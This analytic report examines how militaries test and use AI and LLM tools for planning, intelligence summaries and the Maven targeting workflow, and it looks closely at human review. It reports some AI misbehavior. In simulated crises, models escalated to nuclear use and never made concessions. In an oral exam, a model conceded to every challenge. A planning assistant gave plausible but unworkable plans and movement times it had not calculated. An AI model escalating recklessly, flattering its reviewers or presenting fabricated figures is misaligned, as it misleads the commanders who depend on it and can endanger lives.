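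The enemy ground units held fixed positions, which made the mission easier than a real one. The game is also mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan produce nearly the same battle, and each version's score is effectively based on five plans.

A newer version was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders can now direct its agents by drawing on a shared map, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The laboratory hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no figures on the quality of the plans. It also wants to study which skills planners will need as generative AI changes their work. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian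 Army major, warns against relying too heavily on quantitative metrics, with particular attention to COA-GPT. The StarCraft score is a good example of the problem.

### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has tested machine planning with more people and more tools. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software teams build tools for battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force ran three DASH experiments in 2025, each on a different task.

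DASH 1 tested a function called "perceived actionable entity" (Edwards, *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*, 2025). The name suggests spotting things that call for a response. DASH 2 covered "match effectors", or choosing the best available weapon for an identified target (Department of War, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, 2025). In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British operators and the tools drew up whole courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft to new bases, according to the Air Force's account (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

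| Experiment | Task | Machine speed | Human speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Perceived actionable entity | Seven times faster than people | No separate figure | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 10 COAs in about 8 seconds | 3 COAs in about 16 minutes | On par with people |
| DASH 3 | Draw up multi-domain COAs | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes | Best tool 97 percent viable, people 48 percent |

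The times for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the experiments. He told reporters in September 2025 that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable COAs", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). One plan called for infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The Air Force published the 97 percent figure less than four months after Claude's remarks.

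Both accounts can be true. The general was describing tools that developers had built in two weeks for a different task. In one case in DASH 2, 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force estimated that one change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. A tool that performs as well as people can also still produce bad plans, because people do too. The 97 percent figure applies only to the best tool in DASH 3, and the Air Force does not appear to have published scores for the others.

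The scoring may also have differed. Henley says the DASH simulations did not fully include weather, so people added weather effects such as closed airfields by hand. If the scorers in DASH 3 did not check whether each weapon suited the cloud conditions, a plan with the general's infrared mistake could have counted as viable. The published accounts don't describe the scoring in enough detail to tell.

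Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the DASH team, gave some context for the human score of 48 percent in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training and put the crews under stress. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

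The winning tool's developers had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that the software could use them. In a real crisis there might be no time for that. DASH 3 therefore compared well-prepared software with stressed people doing an unfamiliar job. The result is still evidence in the software's favor, since staffs also face unfamiliar problems in war, but it does not show that the tool would beat an experienced staff on a familiar problem. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating COAs is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

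It is unclear how many of the tools used LLMs. Ohlund's team watched for hallucinations and saw none, and Ohlund mentioned LLMs as a particular risk. But ordinary optimization software can also match weapons to targets, so the results may not apply to a planning agent.

Systems that generate many plans can also generate many invalid ones. In DASH 2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and if 97 percent were valid, about nine would be. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A plan that scorers count as viable may therefore still need substantial work.

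The experiments have continued with a sprint, photographed in May 2026, in which a Space Force member led the crew and the Air Force tried a faster way to buy such tools (Henley, 2026). The unclassified setup is meant to let tools move directly to classified command networks, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*.

### Language models in simulated crises

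A plan that passes every check on fuel, range and weather can still start a wider war. Researchers have studied that risk mostly by having LLMs play national leaders. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five LLMs chose from 27 preset actions in a simulated 14-day crisis. All of them escalated at first and none later de-escalated, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have also escalated.

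In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

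Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

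In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a larger study by CSIS and Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single questions instead of having them play games. They used 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times with the options in random order, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose actual use less than 2 percent of the time.

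That is far from the rates in Payne's games. The two studies used mostly different models, but both included GPT-5.2. Payne's games also ran over many turns against an armed opponent, with one state's leader described as tolerant of risk. The difference suggests that the setup affects the result at least as much as any fixed tendency in the model does.

Neither study can show how often a planning tool would recommend something reckless, because a simulated leader decides for a whole country and must pick from a list, while a staff tool drafts options within a mission that someone else has set. Officers can change or reject those options, and the tool can also suggest steps that the studies' lists leave out. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to some arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

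The consistency results are more useful to a staff. All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question. A planner who asks once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. Asking five times is an easy check, but consistent answers can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. The study had no human comparison, so it is unclear whether officers would have been more consistent.

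An exercise at the Army War College in July 2025 more closely resembled staff work. Army strategists studying there used Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI, while developing a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. However, the students left Taiwan out of their proposals, and Donovan did not prompt them to consider it.

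### Catching an unworkable plan

The most detailed account of reviewers catching mistakes comes from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, which used AI during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three of its captains described the results for the Modern War Institute. The officers developed the courses of action by hand and used AI mainly for the related paperwork. In one case, a plans officer talked through the operation for 20 minutes, and the staff had a draft order half an hour later.

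The section chiefs found serious mistakes in the AI's output. It contained wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that mark stages of an operation), invented names for control measures, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains warn that any of these could have led to friendly fire or a missed linkup.

These reviewers knew what the order should contain because their own staff had written the plan. Officers lose that advantage when a machine drafts the plan.

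In a second War College game in July 2025, a team asked Donovan, running GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan ignored limits on resources but looked sound, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, the players realized that it would not work, yet one still said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay, though they call their evidence anecdotal. They recommend that people think about a problem before asking the AI. The organizers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the outset, so delaying use of the AI may not be enough by itself.

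Better software would prevent some of these errors. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that, during a secret-level war game that May, Donovan produced movement times without calculating them. An agent that sends the numbers to a calculator should avoid that mistake, but reviewers would still need to see the plan's assumptions, as with Thunderforge's simulations.

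The reviewer also needs to know the subject. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programs, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people can check AI on narrow tasks because they have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like. In DASH 3, however, the machines did best against crews working outside their own fields, who would have been poorly qualified to review the machines' plans. The airman with no electronic warfare experience, for example, could hardly have judged a plan to jam a radar. A unit that adopts such tools for their strength on unfamiliar problems will need specialists to check the results.

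Questioning the model is a weaker check than it seems. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report that four commercial models all passed the school's oral examination in early 2026. But the models tended to concede when the examiners challenged them. Claude, the top scorer, answered a challenge on a planning error with "Of course. You're right." If a model concedes to good and bad objections alike, a reviewer can't use its agreement to judge whether an objection is sound. The exam tested knowledge of strategy rather than finished plans, and the examiners knew they were grading AI.

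The published results of these trials don't appear to include how many errors the reviewers missed. The COA-GPT test used scripted feedback, and the crisis simulations had no reviewers. The brigade could list only the errors it found. The published DASH scores are for the plans, but Air Force researchers also collected data on the operators' performance and workload in DASH 2, which may include relevant figures. Thunderforge's 36 percent claim is about planning time. Automation bias is some reason to expect reviewers to miss errors, especially in a plan that looks polished.

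Researchers could measure this fairly simply by planting known errors in a set of plans, giving officers a realistic amount of time to review them, and counting the errors they miss. Suppose a tool produces ten plans and three are unworkable. If the staff catches none of them and picks a plan at random, it has a 30 percent chance of choosing a bad one. If it catches two, eight plans remain and the chance falls to 12.5 percent. The same tool could therefore be more than twice as likely to lead one staff to a bad plan as another, and a score for the tool alone would not show that difference.

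## Language models in intelligence reporting

Officers who check a plan for errors usually have to trust the intelligence behind it. LLMs now summarize some of that intelligence, and at least one agency distributes imagery products made without human involvement. US rules require intelligence agencies to give sources, state uncertainty and include alternative explanations in their analysis. A summary that a headquarters makes for its own use probably falls outside these rules, so whoever requested it has to check it.

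### Sorting, translation and summary

AI entered intelligence work at the sorting stage because agencies collect far more than people can look at. According to *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, published by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the agency uses image-recognition models, which are not LLMs, to locate objects and direct analysts to "abnormal or significant activity". CSIS reports that analysts using the Maven Smart System remain responsible for validating the labels that such models attach. An analyst who sees the image beside its label can quickly judge whether the label is right, but this check does not cover objects the model never flagged.

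The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a crisis-response force, used generative AI while deployed to the Pacific in 2024. DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific* describes two uses. Major Victor Castro, a communications officer, said the unit had a model summarize situation reports and similar material, and that the unit had tools on both unclassified and classified systems. Captain Kristin Enzenauer said a tool from the company Vannevar Labs found mentions of the unit in foreign media and summarized them for a briefing to commanders, "probably biweekly".

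The media summaries seem fairly low-risk, since missing an article about the unit rarely endangers anyone and a regular briefing leaves time to open the originals. Situation reports, by contrast, can determine where a commander sends fuel or troops that day. The officers gave no accuracy figures for either use and did not say who compared the summaries with the source material. The Marine Corps issued its rule on verifying outputs only in December 2024, when most of the deployment was over.

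Much foreign media is not in English, so a tool like this may have to translate as well as select. An officer who does not read the language cannot check the translation without a linguist or a second tool.

### What a finished report must contain

Army intelligence still treats assessment as human work. Mitchell (2026) reported in November, in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, that Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, praised AI for recognizing targets but said automated analysis "doesn't exist today". Damchik accepted that AI speeds up research and database queries. His remark about automated analysis is better evidence of what Army intelligence trusts than of what the newest models can do. Research and analysis are also hard to separate, because summarizing forty reports requires judging which ones matter.

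ODNI, the office that sets the rules for US intelligence agencies, lists nine standards for analysts' work. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* adds detailed rules on citations. An LLM summary can meet some of these requirements more easily than others:

| Standard | What it requires | Can an LLM summary meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Numbered citations to the most original usable source, with a description of its quality | Partly; software can attach the links, but someone has to check that they support the text |
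| Likelihood | One of seven set ranges, each with its own terms | Yes, if the model keeps the analyst's term |
| Confidence | How well the evidence, the logic and the analyst's knowledge support a judgment | It can repeat an analyst's confidence, but a level that the model supplies needs an analyst to stand behind it |
| Facts and judgments | A clear distinction between information, assumptions and conclusions | Partly; shortening a text can merge them |
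| Alternatives | Other plausible explanations, and signs that would point to them | Partly; models can list them easily, but a short summary may leave them out |
| Change | How the judgment differs from earlier ones | Only with access to the earlier reports |
| Accuracy | Among other things, that the reader gets the message the analyst meant to send | Possibly, but only a comparison with the original can show it |

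Under these standards, a model that changes "likely" to "very likely" moves the judgment into a higher probability range, and an editor who hasn't seen the original could take the new phrase for the analyst's own.

Analysts and agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently because the directive did not define them, according to the National Intelligence University. An LLM that combines reports from three agencies could copy "moderate confidence" correctly from each and still mislead a reader who assumes the phrase means the same thing in all three.

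LLMs are probably most useful for meeting the standard on analysis of alternatives, provided they work on an analyst's draft. As with Thunderforge, people can review a model's criticism more easily than a finished product it wrote. For example, an analyst can ask for five other explanations of a troop movement and reject the ones that make no sense.

The larger problem is that ODNI's definition of a disseminated analytic product probably excludes reports that military staffs write for their own use, such as a Marine staff's summary of its own situation reports. The definition covers products that an intelligence agency's analysts created, that the agency "reviewed or validated", and that went to readers outside the agency. Commanders may therefore receive a carefully sourced report from an agency and an unsourced one from their own staff.

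In a crisis, or for time-sensitive or unit-level military operations, an agency may send a report without its sources even if the sourcing rules cover it. The agency then has 30 days to reissue the report with full sourcing, by which time the operation may be over.

### Products that no analyst has touched

Some intelligence now reaches its readers without any human review. In 2025, NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency labels such products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. He described them as "100 percent machine-generated" and suggested that they already circulate at the highest levels of government. The products come from imagery, so the models are probably mostly image-recognition systems, not LLMs.

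Software fills in the label for each product. The label distinguishes machine exploitation, in which a model interprets the image, from machine dissemination, in which software sends the result to readers. A report that software only delivers still has a human check if an analyst interpreted the image, but if a model interpreted it, the reader may be the first person able to question the result.

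Whitworth wanted commanders, the secretary of defense and the president to have this information so they could "assess and possibly ask additional questions". Labeling the reports is much better than letting these readers assume that an analyst had looked at the imagery. But they have little time and usually no training in imagery analysis, and they cannot learn from the words "machine-generated" alone how often the machine is wrong. If a model identifies each aircraft correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, a report on ten aircraft has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. With an error rate on the label, a commander would know when to ask for an analyst. NGA has not released the label's full text, so it may already include one.

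Whitworth also said that targeting, warning and safety of navigation may need a human double-check. The agency does not appear to have published a list of the products that get one. The categories can overlap, since a routine count of aircraft at an airfield may later be used as evidence for a strike there. Anyone who reuses the count needs to know that no analyst verified it, which they can tell only if the label is still attached.

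### Deciding who may read a report

Before an ally receives a US intelligence report, someone has to confirm that policy allows its release. Maven has a function for this called Machine-Assisted Disclosure. Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe a portal that tracks disclosure policy, processes requests and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. The portal includes an "LLM-powered policy library".

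CSIS's account does not identify who decides that a product is releasable. If a disclosure officer decides and the software only delivers the report, the LLM is a reference tool whose answer the officer can check against the policy. If the software acts on the LLM's reading of the policy, the first person to notice a mistake may be the allied officer who opens the report. The United States cannot undo a mistaken release, though it can correct a mistaken refusal the next day.

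Detailed sourcing makes an intelligence report harder to release to allies. Under a given policy, the United States might be able to tell an ally where a radar is but not that it found the radar by intercepting signals. The sourcing rules allow agencies to modify or remove such details in a sanitized copy, so the ally's planners may get the same claim with less evidence to check it against.

The model behind the policy library may also have changed. Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's LLM features, but by September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A new model may produce different outputs from the same policy, so the Pentagon would need to repeat any earlier tests of the library.

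The Pentagon also plans to use AI for classification, which determines how secret a piece of information is. In a memo of October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a small-scale pilot within six months (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The pilot uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which the memo describes as a suite of "artificial intelligence-aided tools" from the Air Force. The Pentagon was rolling out ACME by November 24 (Federal News Network, 2026, *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling*).

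There is a good case for automation here. An Air Force notice cited high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. At one minute per page, the backlog would take 1,000 people more than a year. Over-classification also keeps information from allies and units that need it.

The memo is ambiguous about the human role. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the Pentagon's original classification decisions, in which an official determines for the first time that information needs protection. That could mean a searchable record of officials' decisions or a system that makes them. The Air Force's request to industry supports the first reading. It asked for an "AI-assisted" capability to manage Executive Order 13526 and related rules, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. That order reserves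 original classification for the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority.

Formally, a designated person still has to make each original decision, but the order does not specify how closely that person must examine an AI's suggestion. The Pentagon had not told reporters which models the pilot would use. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that most information is probably not sensitive enough for a misclassification to matter much. He worried that AI could make mistakes faster, and that nobody would catch a sensitive item before it was shared. Such a mistake could also spread if disclosure software relied on the wrong marking, though there is no public sign that ACME and Maven's disclosure function are connected.

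### When a summary drops the word "unconfirmed"

A summary can leave out the caveats in a careful report. In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency writes that, according to an unconfirmed claim from a new source, an air-defense battery has left a port. An LLM condenses this and 39 other reports into one page for a planning staff. It writes that the battery has left the port, without mentioning that the claim is unconfirmed or that the source is new.

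A planner reads only the page and designs option A, a helicopter landing at the port, with an estimated 2 percent chance of losing a helicopter. Option B, a landing farther down the coast, has a 5 percent chance of such a loss, so the planner recommends A.

If claims like this one are true 60 percent of the time, there is a 40 percent chance that the battery is still there. If the battery would raise the chance of a loss from 2 to 30 percent, option A's overall risk is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 30, or 13.2 percent. That is more than twice the risk of option B, but the planner didn't see this because the summary left out one word from the original claim.

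Proofreading would not catch the error, because the sentence is fluent and its subject matter comes from a real report. The person who ran the summary had both texts and could have compared them. A planner could also ask the LLM how reliable the claim was, and it might well answer correctly if it still had the report, but nothing on the page would prompt the question.

LLMs and staff officers both drop caveats, and there appear to be no public figures on whether LLMs do so more often in military use. Software could prevent many of these errors by copying each source's description, unchanged, into a column beside the summary. This would fit the existing sourcing rules, which require analysts to note and explain any substantial change to a source's description.

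The error becomes harder to find as the plan moves forward. The targeting cycle requires intelligence agencies to vet the intelligence behind a proposed target, so a specialist may go back to the original report, but a planning assumption about a port may get no such review. By the time the commander compares the options, the missing battery may appear only as a blank space on a map or a zero in a simulation. A commander who approves option A from the briefing will never see the word "unconfirmed", and one who asks for the original report may be the first person to read it since the LLM condensed it.

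People are less likely to ask questions when deadlines are shorter. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

ODNI tells intelligence analysts to state any assumption an argument depends on and to explain what follows if it is wrong. Planners could adopt the same rule. The planner would then have to write that option A depends on the battery having left, and the commander could ask to see one report instead of forty.

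## Language models inside the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System (MSS) puts intelligence, planning and strike orders on one map, so a doubtful report can appear on the same screen as the strike that depends on it. The system combines several kinds of software, though press accounts often call it an AI targeting system. Image-recognition models find objects, workflow software moves a possible target from one desk to the next, and LLMs mostly answer questions about the results and draft options. People click to confirm the work at several points, but some of these confirmations verify very little of it.

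### Models, map and language layer

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone video with software, because analysts could not watch it all. It produced image-recognition models that mark vehicles, people and other objects. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System (MSS) to show those detections alongside other data. Another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), connects large language models (LLMs) to MSS.

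| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-recognition models | Drone video, satellite images | A box and a label | Labeling a bus as a military truck, or missing it |
| MSS | Detections, intelligence reports, positions of friendly forces | A shared map, a targeting workflow, a ranked list of strike assets | Showing an outdated position |
| AIP and its LLMs | Questions, documents, detections already in MSS | Answers, summaries, proposed courses of action | Stating a conclusion that the data do not support |

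Most of the public evidence on accuracy concerns the image-recognition models. The first ones, which the Pentagon sent to Somalia, were wrong more than half the time, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In test results that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. These figures are out of date because developers have retrained the models many times, and they don't measure how well an LLM summarizes a report.

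LLMs were a late addition to the Maven Smart System (MSS). Forecast International's *AI in Iran* argues that MSS could presumably work without Claude, the Anthropic model it used, though operators would have to do more steps by hand. The article describes its account of the system's structure as somewhat speculative, but the dates support it, since the 18th Airborne Corps was testing MSS for targeting in 2020, four years before Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership.

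Officials say MSS processes about 6 million pages a day for intelligence and operations (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At two minutes a page, reading them all would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days. People can therefore see only a small share of the pages, and software must choose much of what they see. It is unclear how many of the pages pass through an LLM.

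### From a detection to a strike

Suppose a drone films a truck with long tubes on its bed. CSIS has described what an MSS user can do with such a detection. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through live-fire exercises. Together their accounts suggest roughly this sequence:

1. Sensors send data to the map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
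2. An image-recognition model labels the truck a rocket launcher, and a yellow box appears around it.
3. **An analyst looks at the image and accepts or rejects the label.**
4. An operator selects the detection and moves it into a targeting workflow.
5. **Staff check that the truck is a lawful and valid target, and rank it against others.**
6. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
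7. **The chain of command approves or refuses the strike.**
8. The operator sends the order and a unit fires.
9. Analysts study new imagery and record the damage in MSS.

In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, gave a public demonstration that made the process look much simpler. He described its start as "left click, right click, left click", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A former senior defense official told the outlet that the video was an "extended Palantir commercial" and that viewers would wrongly conclude AI was running the war. The quoted parts of the demonstration leave out the legal check that Probasco's account includes in step 5. A short demonstration could easily omit this check, so its absence is weak evidence that staffs skip it in practice.

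### What each click confirms

The Pentagon does not appear to have published what a user formally certifies with each click. The order of the steps and the ordinary rules of the targeting cycle suggest the following:

| Click | What it confirms | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the label | The object is what the label says | Whether anyone may lawfully strike it |
| Move the detection into the workflow | Only that the work may go on | Everything else |
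| Validate the target | It is lawful and worth striking | Whether the intelligence behind it is current |
| Choose a strike asset | The weapon can reach the target and suits it | Whether the target is right |
| Approve the strike | A person with authority accepts the case for it | Any mistake that the earlier checks missed |
| Send the order | Only that the approved strike may go ahead | Whether the situation has changed since the approval |

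The analyst at step 3 should reject the label if the truck is carrying water pipes. If the truck is a rocket launcher parked outside a clinic, the label is correct and the analyst can accept it, so someone at step 5 has to notice the clinic. A commander who sees that a colleague has "validated" the detection needs to know whether the colleague checked the label or the surroundings.

The speed of review matters even for the simplest check. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have been right each time, since many images are easy to judge. But suppose a model labels 100 objects as launchers and 20 of the labels are wrong. An analyst who rejects 16 of the wrong labels passes on 84 targets, about 5 percent of them mistakes. One who works faster and rejects only four passes on 96, about 17 percent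 of them mistakes, but both analysts are recorded as having reviewed every label.

People were already doing less of this work before LLMs arrived. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that MSS's developers counted six points in their decision cycle where a person was involved. With MSS, computers replaced the person at three of these points, and the person became a supervisor at a fourth. People still made the final decision to strike. Manson's figures come from reporting in 2023 and 2024, and the interview does not list the six points.

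A planned strike involves more people than the sequence above suggests. Forecast International lists an intelligence directorate that keeps a database of possible targets and "no strike" sites, a specialist who matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer who advises the commander. MSS may shorten some of these stages without removing the people. But a lawyer who reviews a case on the map relies on information from the database, so an outdated entry could mislead both the lawyer and the commander.

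### Where the LLMs come in

In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that LLMs speed up the processes around a quick decision. They do not draw the yellow boxes. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson for the book that LLMs can help analysts interpret what an adversary intends, develop possible courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of detections, according to a summary by CSIS.

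Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe three tools for this:

- **Maven Threads** lets users carry out tasks and one-off analyses with documents they upload. An officer might load 20 patrol reports and ask which ones mention a particular bridge.
- **Maven Agent Studio** provides interactive assistants that have an organization's own information and tools. A fires section could have an assistant that looks up ammunition stocks.
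- **Maven Logic** lets people build, test and release functions that run on an LLM, without writing code. One such function might pull the place, time and unit from every new report.

These hypothetical examples show how the check changes from tool to tool. A Threads user chose the documents and can open them to check the answer. An Agent Studio user may be relying on instructions that a colleague wrote, as with shared agents on GenAI.mil. With Logic, there may be no conversation. If a function runs on every incoming report, the main check could be the test its builder ran before release, and users might see only a new dot on the map. The published descriptions do not specify who has to test a function or how many examples the test must cover.

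In Palantir's demonstrations, language models do more than answer questions. In a 2023 video illustrating planned features, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action, and uses the same screen to advance parts of the plan. In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir described an AIP agent that took in detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps.

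Forecast International maintains that Claude did not directly recommend targets. Even if that is true, the model could still have considerable influence over which targets people consider. For example, if an officer has 3,000 detections and asks an agent which ten deserve attention, the other 2,990 may get no human review that day.

An LLM can also find a false pattern in correct detections. Suppose an officer asks which of two sites has more launcher activity at night. MSS holds 30 detections from site A and ten from site B, so the LLM answers A. But the drone watched A for 60 hours and B for only ten, so B had twice as many detections per hour of watching. All 40 detections are correct, so analysts could validate every one without finding the problem. The officer would have to ask how long the drone had watched each site, or someone would have to design the tool to show it.

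It is also unclear whether agents receive only detections that an analyst has accepted. In CSIS's description of the blog post, detections from an outside AI system go into MSS and then to agents for querying. The description does not mention an analyst checking them in between, though one may. If none does, an LLM could write a fluent assessment based on detections that nobody has checked, and an analyst who later rejected one of them would also have to withdraw the assessment.

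The move away from Anthropic's models that Vincent reported would also affect these tools. Palantir says its software can work with many models, but anyone who tested an assistant or a Logic function with Claude would need to test it again with the new model.

### From approval to weapon

In most public accounts of MSS, a person approves a target and other people then carry out the strike. Software can considerably shorten the process after approval. Rozouvan's *Special Report*, an article for the defense publisher Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. Parts of Palantir's platform, which underlies MSS, can be automated so that once an operator approves a target, the system links the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet.

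In one example, the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defense work, told Janes that a human remains in the loop and that the military can decide, within the law, how much of targeting to automate.

The pilot in this example has a real veto, but whether the pilot could use it well is much less certain, because the public part of the account does not describe what the pilot sees. If the pilot has only a set of coordinates, they could refuse because a friendly aircraft is in the way but could hardly tell that the analyst had mislabeled the truck. The soldier's approval on the tablet would then be the last informed check on the target.

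Janes does not report that US forces use this arrangement. Palantir gave the demonstration in London, and the conversations covered European militaries, some further along than others. But the demonstration shows that US commands could probably have such a link if they asked for it. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defense official made the same distinction between "doing targeting off of" MSS and handing targets to people for review, and called such a change "a big deal".

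Linking MSS directly to a missile would also matter legally. Probasco classes MSS as a decision-support system, which would usually put it outside Directive 3000.09. But Kraus reports that General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven is a weapons system and expected that "all this stuff will become automated". A direct link would make Donahue's description easier to defend. If the Pentagon's lawyers accepted that description, the directive's rules on realistic testing and understandable interfaces would apply.

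### The fivefold claim

The best-known estimate of the LLMs' effect on targeting speed comes from an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book. According to CSIS, the official said that LLMs bring a fivefold increase, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold, and a job that once took ten hours would take one hour with computer vision alone and 12 minutes with LLMs added.

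CSIS doesn't explain how targeting speed was measured. It could mean the time to process one target or the number of targets a staff handles in a day. The baseline could come from an exercise or a war, and the official may have been estimating. There is also no matching figure for errors, so we can't tell whether the number of mistakes per target rose, fell or stayed the same.

The claimed fivefold speedup is plausible for some tasks. An LLM can search a thousand reports for a place name in seconds, and a fivefold gain there would be modest. The claim is harder to believe for the whole sequence unless people also spend less time on each check. If the one-hour job includes 20 minutes of human review, cutting the total to 12 minutes requires a shorter review, even if the software takes no time.

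### Speed and rigor

CSIS argues that MSS can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence is that users can assign tasks and validate AI labels in the system. This shows that people can review the labels, but not how carefully they do it.

The strongest argument for CSIS's view is that much of the old work was drudgery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. In a 100-hour job split that way, analysis takes three hours. A tenfold gain would cut the job to ten hours, leaving enough time for all three hours of analysis and seven of collection. A fiftyfold gain would cut it to two hours, so the analysis would have to shrink by at least a third. Cukor's percentages were offhand, and software can also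 help with analysis, but the arithmetic suggests that, up to a point, large gains need not reduce rigor.

There is some evidence that users notice when the software goes wrong. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps saw an algorithm's performance fall as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. The corps also matched the output of a famously efficient targeting cell from the Iraq war with far fewer people, but Probasco gives no error rates for either group. Most of the system's new users also won't have developers close at hand, as these soldiers did.

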